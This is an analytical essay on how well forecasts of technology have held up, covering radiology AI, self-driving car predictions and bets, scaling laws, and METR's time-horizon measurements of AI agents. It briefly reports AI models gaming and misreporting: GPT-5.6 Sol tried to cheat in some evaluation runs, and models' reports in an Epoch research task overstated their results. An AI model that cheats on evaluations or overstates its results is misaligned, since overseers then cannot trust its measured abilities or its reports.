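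Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his claim about accuracy. His advice to stop training radiologists was still bad. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if the programs had followed it, the country would have had roughly a thousand fewer new radiologists a year from about 2021, while demand for them was rising.

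### How the three compare

| Field | Predictor | How directly it produced the capability | How completely success could be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computing power | Directly: more speed gave a deeper search | Completely, by the result of the game |
| Surgical robots | Installed systems and procedures | Hardly at all: surgeons made the decisions | Partly, and often only weeks after the operation |
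| Radiology software | Accuracy on images and number of products | Directly for reading images, weakly for the rest of the job | Well for a single finding, poorly for the whole job |

Both properties mattered, and radiology shows that a good score is not enough. Researchers could measure a program's accuracy on breast X-rays almost as cleanly as a chess result, but reading those X-rays was only one task in the job that Hinton's forecast covered. In chess, the scored task was the whole job, which was to win games.

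Performance can also be measured much sooner in chess than in cancer screening. Ken Thompson could measure the value of an extra ply of search with a 20-game match. When screening software misses a cancer, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next X-ray, usually a year or more later. By then the developer may have replaced the software.

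## The record of dated forecasts and bets

Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Forecasters of self-driving cars gave dates at least as readily, and most of those dates have now passed.

The table lists forecasts with a date and a milestone that an outsider can check, at least roughly. Rinehart (2024) collected many of the company targets in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*. Three of the forecasters were not selling cars: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded a maker of home cleaning robots; and John Carmack, a video game programmer.

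| Forecaster and date | Reasoning | Milestone | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | Company plan | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
| Christiano, April 2016 | Seven years is a long time | 60% chance of self-driving taxis in 10 US cities by July 2023 | Reached in 2026 |
| Musk, June 2016 | Self-driving was basically solved | Complete autonomy in under two years | Customers must still supervise |
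| Ford, August 2016 | Company plan | A taxi with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Missed |
| General Motors | Company plan | Mass production of such cars by 2019 | Missed |
| Business Insider | Adoption curve | 10 million autonomous vehicles by 2020 | Missed, unless driver assistance counts |
| Brooks, January 2018 | New technology spreads slowly | No taxi service with free choice of pickup and destination before 2032 | Disputed |
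| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, May 2018 | Supply agreement | Up to 62,000 minivans for Waymo | About 4,000 cars of all types |
| Musk, April 2019 | Cars already had the hardware | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, about 1,300 now |
| Brooks, May 2019 | All robotaxi trials still had safety staff | No Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2020 | Correct |
| Carmack, 2022 | None given | Level 5 cars in a big US city by January 1, 2030 | Open |
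| Christiano, July 2023 | Companies' announcements | Even chance of 10 of the 50 largest US cities by January 2026 | Reached later in 2026 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Tesla's launch plan | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Opened in June with a monitor aboard |
| Musk, April 2025 | Customers' cars would drive themselves | Millions of autonomous Teslas in late 2026 | About 1,300 robotaxis |
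| Musk, December 2026 | None given | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Open |

Few of these forecasters named a predictor, and none said what value it would have to reach. The table is therefore more a test of their judgment than of extrapolating trends.

### Musk's dates

Every year from 2016 to 2024, Musk gave at least one date for self-driving cars, usually no more than two years ahead, and Tesla missed all of them. In June 2016 he expected complete autonomy by about the middle of 2018. Ten and a half years later, he expects it by the end of 2027, about nine and a half years after the earlier date.

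Musk's recent promises about launches in small zones came closer, missing by months instead of years. He said in January 2025 that paid, unsupervised rides would start in Austin that June. The service opened that month, but with safety monitors until early 2026. As Brooks noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Musk also wanted to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025. None had driverless Tesla rides by then, but three of the six got them during 2026.

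Musk's promise for 2027 is broad, like his older ones. Besides being 99% confident, he told shareholders that he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere that year. trend.at reports his caveat that regulators will decide when people can use it, which makes the forecast hard to check. If most countries still forbid driverless Teslas at the end of 2027, Musk can say that the software would have worked there, and nobody will have been able to test it.

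Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after s successes in n attempts, as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Applying it to Musk's record alone, and counting each year from 2016 to 2024 as one failed attempt, gives 1/11, or about 9%. The rule ignores Tesla's progress, including the cars that now drive with nobody aboard, so 9% may be too low for a modest version of the claim. That figure is probably too high for "everywhere on Earth", because Tesla's own plan for 2027 covers only certain zones.

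### Company targets and adoption curves

Ford set an unusually clear target. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reports that its chief executive promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for a commercial ride service within five years, with sales to consumers later. But in 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, its self-driving venture with Volkswagen. By the end of 2025, about four years after Ford's deadline, Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in cars of this kind in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

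In 2018 Waymo planned for a far larger fleet than it has today. At the end of May, Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 minivans to Waymo, and the companies announced that Waymo would take up to 62,000 more, according to Fortune (2018). Quartz (2018) reported that Waymo "has ordered 62,000" minivans, but that number was the maximum. Waymo had also ordered 20,000 electric Jaguars in March, so the two deals covered up to 82,000 vehicles, about 20 times Waymo's fleet in October 2026. By May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars and was building its last 2,000.

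The announcement impressed people who followed the field closely. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee had begun covering self-driving more thoroughly a year earlier because he thought large-scale commercial use was near. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), he recalls being excited by the news.

Analysts projected even faster adoption. Rinehart cites Business Insider's forecast of 10 million autonomous vehicles by 2020 and a 2016 World Economic Forum report that expected driverless vehicles to bring society $3.1 trillion in benefits by 2021. Lyft's president at the time expected most of the company's rides to be fully autonomous within five years, but Lyft closed its self-driving unit in 2021. Business Insider's forecast might be roughly right if "autonomous" includes any car that can steer and brake while its driver watches, but very few cars operated without a driver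 in 2020.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in 10 US cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. After losing, he reviewed the bets on the forum LessWrong (Christiano 2023). He had put the chance at 60% in April 2016, at 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

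When the bets came due, he thought only Waymo's Phoenix service might qualify. A reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating or about to start. Another replied that Cruise had a waitlist in San Francisco and that many customers could ride only at night, in half the city. Even the generous count fell short of 10, so the vague wording did not affect the outcome. Three months later Cruise lost its California permits.

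Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40% instead of 50%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he underestimated how far a pretty good system is from one that is good enough. He also trusted the experts too little. The three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars thought 50% seemed crazy, and he now accepts that experts may know about obstacles they can't easily explain. But he thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the date depended on events nobody could have forecast, such as the pandemic.

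He concluded that he should give somewhat more weight to skeptical starting assumptions, and otherwise changed his method little. Such a small change was reasonable. If the true chance of success was 60%, he had a 40% chance of losing, and if it was 35%, he had a 65% chance of losing. The loss therefore favors the lower estimate by only 65 to 40, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should end up about 62% confident in the lower one.

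A dozen independent losses would have favored it by more than 300 to 1, but all his bets depended on nearly the same event, so they amount to about one piece of evidence. Likewise, a single success doesn't show that the people who won would forecast the next technology well.

In the comments, a reader asked whether he would make the same bet for July 2028. He said yes, and gave 2.5 years as his median for 10 of the 50 largest US cities, which put the date at January 2026. Waymo was in five cities then and had passed 10 by the autumn. His second forecast was off by less than a year, compared with about three years for his first. By 2023 he could watch a working service expand, which is much easier than judging in 2016 whether one would exist. (He applied similar odds to transformative AI, a comparison that raises separate questions.)

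### Carmack against Atwood

Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, a cofounder of the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000 that fully autonomous (Level 5) cars will be commercially available to passengers in at least one of the 10 most populous US cities by January 1, 2030. The money will go to the winner's charity. Under the terms Atwood gives in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the car must handle all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, with no attention from the passenger. Atwood thinks everyone underestimates the difficulty.

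The bet requires a car that can drive anywhere, though the service need only exist in one city. In the readers' discussion of *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a Google employee who did not work on Waymo favored Carmack, because anyone could already book a driverless car in Tempe, next to Phoenix. But Waymo's service is Level 4. If the bet had specified Level 4, Carmack would already have won, because Waymo serves both Los Angeles and Phoenix. As written, the bet favors Atwood because, as Brooks points out, no company claims to have reached Level 5. If Musk is right about 2027, Carmack will win two years early.

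### Brooks's scorecards

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He wrote in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) that he made them because people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration. Many of the predictions were that an event would not happen before a given year.

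| Brooks's prediction for the United States | Date given | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | None exists |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo serves 13 to 15 areas |
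| Driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and destination, even in a restricted area | Not before 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service comes close |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city has plans to |

Brooks was right about most of the hype he attacked. In 2019, after Musk promised a million robotaxis, he predicted that there would be no Tesla taxis without a safety driver at the end of 2020. In his January 2026 scorecard, he reviewed 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 whose dates had passed had come true.

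The form of Brooks's predictions also helped him. His prediction that a reserved freeway lane would come "not before 2021" is correct even if nobody ever builds one, so it can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, acknowledged this and said he might mark such a prediction as too optimistic if the event still hadn't happened years later. He judges that he has been slightly too optimistic overall.

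Brooks wrote in a note dated January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the taxi service he had predicted for 2032 or later, and that it had arrived eight years early. He did not count his prediction as a miss, because remote workers help the cars and because the cars have fewer choices of where to stop than a human driver. He gave an incident from November 2025 as one reason for his doubts. He had stepped in front of a Waymo car three times to keep it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a pallet hanging out, and he inferred that a remote worker finally turned the car around.

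Critics think Rodney Brooks keeps changing the criteria for his predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion, one user complained that probably nothing Waymo did would qualify. Another suggested that he post his predictions on a platform such as Metaculus, which settles forecasts for its users. In a later thread, calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a user accused him of "rules lawyering" and cited about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2024.

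That figure covers only test cars, so it does not refute Brooks's claim. But his figure was also wrong, at least for late 2026. He wrote that remote workers were believed to step in every few miles, while Waymo's California cars stopped for such help about once every 206 miles in the third quarter.

The critics' best evidence is in Brooks's earlier writing. Brooks (2019) gave three tests for an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, paying members of the public who choose where to go, and streets shared with ordinary traffic. He did not mention remote help. Waymo's Phoenix service seems to have passed all three the following year. Brooks's 2019 post also required that riders be able to go anywhere an ordinary taxi goes, which Waymo's small zone did not allow, but his 2018 prediction had explicitly permitted a restricted area.

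In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks agreed to count services with remote operators toward his 50-city prediction, which he expects to win anyway. He left the 2032 prediction open. If he relaxed the definition there too, his only remaining defense would be Waymo's limited choice of stops. He seems to have been right about how slowly the service would spread, but too pessimistic by most of a decade about when a usable one would appear.

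### How late the optimists and the skeptics were

When optimists forecast a first service or service in a handful of cities, it arrived a few years late. Christiano forecast service in 10 cities within seven years, and it took about 10. Ford forecast a taxi without a steering wheel within five years, and another company did it in nine. Forecasts of large numbers did far worse. Six years after Musk's deadline for a million robotaxis, that number is still nearly 800 times Tesla's fleet.

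Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before founding the company Aurora, said in 2019 interviews that he expected small deployments within five years and tens of thousands of vehicles on the road in about the same time. A reader quoted these interviews under Brooks's 2019 post. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its fleet is still only about 4,000 cars.

Skeptics tended to make the opposite mistake and treat slow growth as failure. A commenter on John Quiggin's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021) wrote that the weakness of current AI would "continue to make them not happen". Waymo had by then been carrying the public without drivers for more than a year. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a Los Angeles Times column from January 2024, described skeptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets.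 But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo was about to grow faster than ever. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Ehsan reports that these cars began rolling out in Austin that September.

### Incentives, vague milestones and selection

Musk has strong reasons to give early dates. Ehsan reports that self-driving supports much of Tesla's $1.68 trillion market value, and that the stock trades at about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027. The 99% figure is Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance, so missing it would have few formal consequences for him. In 2024 a US judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over his earlier dates after Tesla argued that they were "corporate puffery".

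Incentives cannot fully explain the errors, because people with nothing to sell made similar ones. Quiggin, an economist, extrapolated from self-driving cars' early successes on desert courses, which he later realized were the easiest part of the problem. He also admitted to wishful thinking, as someone approaching 75 who never much liked driving. He, Christiano and Lee changed their minds within a few years, while Musk kept giving dates. Incentives probably explain the confidence and repetition better than they explain the initial error.

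Vague milestones make it hard to say how wrong the optimists and the skeptics were. Business Insider's readers could take "autonomous" to mean empty cars, and Brooks could say that cars with nobody in them were not "driverless."

The table also overrepresents famous failures. Musk takes up a third of its rows, and people remember his dates because he missed them. Christiano argues that experts were never wildly optimistic, and that the impression that they were comes mostly from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Investors had put at least $160 billion into self-driving by late 2022, according to Rinehart, but a modest chance of a very large market could justify that investment.

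Accurate forecasts attract less notice. Waymo promised Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened both, then promised five more cities for 2026 and opened more than that. The people who took the other side of Christiano's bets all won, but they appear only in his account of losing. Many who doubted the cars would ever work gave no date, so their forecasts can't be scored. A fair measure of how well people forecast self-driving would need a sample chosen before anyone knew the results, and neither Musk's promises nor Brooks's 20 executives were chosen that way.

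## What scaling trends have predicted about general AI

Forecasters of general AI usually name the measure they base their forecasts on, unlike most people who gave dates for self-driving cars, so their reasoning is easier to check. Most have extrapolated trends in either training compute or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Companies also publish a third trend, the growth in how much people use their models.

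### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers measure its progress by the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss fell smoothly as a power of training compute. The exponent was only about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times the compute.

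The returns were small but very predictable. According to *Scaling Laws*, a chapter in an online textbook, developers rely on this when they train a series of small models, fit the curve and then commit as much as a year of computing to one large model. The formula depends on the training method, however. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them, and that smaller models trained on more text reached a lower loss with the same compute.

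Scaling laws have forecast loss well, but they don't predict how low a model's loss must be before it can, for example, fix a bug in a large program. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that show how loosely loss and ability are connected. The figures compare each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index places all the tests on one scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking all of them.

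| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, gives figures showing that OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A forecaster going by loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. o3's extra capability came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the loss does not measure. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so only models from the same company are comparable. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, and says that it tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

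In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster than before, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but growth in the capability index did not speed up nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens as they work on a problem.

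### Forecasts that turned compute into dates

The best-known attempt to predict a date from compute is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Moravec, Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute was needed. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in a billion seconds, or 32 years. This was the starting point for one of six estimates of the training compute needed. The highest estimate, about 10^41 operations, was based on the computation that animals' nervous systems had done over the whole of evolution.

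Cotra gave each estimate a weight, then projected that hardware would get cheaper, companies would spend more on training, and better algorithms would lower the threshold. The forecast date was the year in which the largest affordable training run would reach the threshold. Cotra's median was around 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

Cotra was more candid about the threshold than Musk was about his 10 billion miles, because the report gave a wide probability distribution for it. But if the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, they would take 34 years to get from 10^24 to 10^41, so most of the uncertainty about the date came from the threshold.

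It is too early to judge Cotra's date, but the assumed rate of algorithmic progress was clearly too low. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, whose *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the basis of the capability index, estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Over five years, halving the requirement every 2.5 years makes compute four times as effective, while a sixfold yearly gain makes it almost 8,000 times as effective. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, and nobody knows whether the sixfold rate will last. Even so, an error of this size in a secondary input can move a forecast by decades.

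### Frontier models trained with less compute than expected

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Someone replied that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

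Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. A Claude model trained three years later with less than 10^26 operations therefore used at most five times as much compute. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the compute used in individual training runs would have expected a much less capable model.

Lawmakers also relied on computing power as a predictor. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define the frontier models they regulate. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in one run.

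Computing power still matters. Companies use it to do experiments, generate training data and run models, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The total has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new capacity was doubling every nine months. A forecast based on the industry's total compute may therefore be more accurate than one based on the largest training run.

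The contributions of compute and algorithms also can't be separated cleanly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Researchers credit the fourfold gain to algorithms, even though it depends on the larger run.

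### Extending the speed of research

If better methods drive progress, a forecaster has to predict how quickly researchers will find them, and AI now does part of that research. A November 2026 METR study, based on unusually deep access to Anthropic, found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times.

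Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must grow perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Efficiency depends on researchers' labor and on experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

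Cotra, who now works at METR but was not part of the study, stresses how uncertain this is. Readers also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI after allowing for extra compute, compared with METR's 80%. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. If progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, quadrupling labor alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it 4 times as fast. If this is right, the extrapolation also depends on how long the money for more computers lasts.

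### How METR measures time horizons

Since 2025 the most popular predictor has been METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and paid skilled people to do them, with bonuses for speed or success. They took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. According to the blog emptysqua.re, people failed if they gave up, gave a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, while the AI models had no time limit.

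METR then had each model try the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes people, the fitted chance that the model succeeds is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as

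h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, the horizon becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). The horizon measures how long a task takes people, and a model often finishes the task much faster.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5's horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% success, 30 seconds at 99% and under 2 seconds at 99.9%. The last two figures lie far outside the range that METR tested well, so they shouldn't be taken literally. But they show how much the choice of success rate matters for predicting when AI can work without supervision.

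The gap between the two published horizons has also grown. In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. That is a 14-fold gap, compared with about 5.5-fold for GPT-5. (METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and its estimate for the 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours.)

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the results carried over to real software work, the trend implied that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

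### When models outgrow the tasks

In January 2026 METR revised its test to use 228 tasks, including 31 that were at least eight hours long, up from 14 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The new tasks left the long-run doubling time at seven months but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. They also raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

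A shortage of long tasks became a serious problem within months. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are very few failures from which to estimate its limit. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had tried to cheat (METR 2026). According to R&D World, the time horizon was about 11 hours if these runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, which is well over a year of progress at the recent pace.

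Two reanalyses published in autumn 2026 suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of progress at the shorter lengths may be due to the tasks.

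METR released a larger update on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

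### Forecasts of time horizons and what followed

These measurements allow a check on forecasts from 2025 and early 2026. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, at arguments that progress that year might be very fast. Those arguments had suggested a horizon of eight hours by August, but Greenblatt found a doubling time of about 135 days.

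*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. One commenter in tdo's discussion read its graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March Cotra thought this was too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Later that spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* worked out what would happen if the horizon doubled every month, a pace its author thought unlikely.

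| Forecast | Horizon predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from 50 minutes, as of March 2025 | About 7 hours in November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Very fast progress in 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027* | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 |
| 135-day doubling from 50 minutes, as of August 2025 | About 22 hours in November 2026 | About 40 hours |
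| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | About 40 hours in November |
| Doubling every month | About 11,000 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

Extrapolations that assumed a steady trend were too low, and those that assumed an abrupt acceleration were too high. METR changed its tasks along the way, so the comparisons are rough, but a 55% revision like GPT-5's is small compared with a sixfold error. Extrapolations from the most recent doubling time were off by about a factor of two after 15 months. The Gompertz curves for Waymo and Cruise did much worse in their second year.

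The fitted trend underestimated progress after developers changed their methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The capability index had been rising by 6 points a year before then, and has risen by 14 points a year since (Epoch AI). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Extending the older trend from the first reasoning model would have predicted a score of about 150 in November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176 on Anthropic's version of the index.

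*AI 2027* shows why one number isn't enough to judge a forecast. Its forecast of the 80% time horizon for the end of 2025 was about four times too high, but Mowshowitz considers METR's finding about Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

### Whether growth in use has predicted anything

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Google said it processed 480 trillion tokens in April 2025, compared with 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion that August. All three measures grew quickly, but none came with a threshold at which AI would be able to do a particular job, and none clearly predicted a new capability.

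AI use changes mostly with capability, price and how companies build it into their products. Token use rises when a company adds AI answers to its search engine, and reasoning models use far more tokens for the same question. Willison (2026) cites billing data from 70,000 companies, which in July 2026 spent 28% of their money for Anthropic's models on the older Opus 4.8 and 8% on the more capable but expensive Fable 5.

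Use and capability also grew fastest in different areas. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming, one of the skills in which models have improved most. The usual explanation for that improvement, given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

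Use within AI companies may be an exception, because AI's work there goes into making the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Capabilities advanced only about twice as fast, so even there, growth in output was a poor measure of growth in capability.

### Paid projects and research

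The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI on 240 freelance projects that people had been paid to do, such as designing a product, editing a video or building a small game. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

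The time horizon would have overestimated the success rate both times. GPT-5's curve gives a 21% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task. With a 40-hour horizon and a β between 0.5 and 0.8, GPT-6 Astra's chance would be 65% to 73%, but its actual score matched what GPT-5's curve had implied about a year earlier. A mismatch isn't surprising, since METR's tasks are mostly software and many freelance projects involve visual design. The horizon did correctly predict a large improvement, and anyone who dismissed AI agents because of the 2.5% score would have been badly wrong within 13 months.

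Other comparisons with everyday work show an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam converted capability scores into METR's units to get the benchmark-based horizons, which adds some error, but hardly enough to explain a 33-fold gap. Employees' tasks also have unstated requirements and no automatic check. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

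In research too, models do better on work that is easy to check than on work that needs judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their reports overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a project called CRUX in which agents wrote papers on unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected the papers. CRUX's members had recorded their predictions before the runs, which few forecasters in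 this field do.

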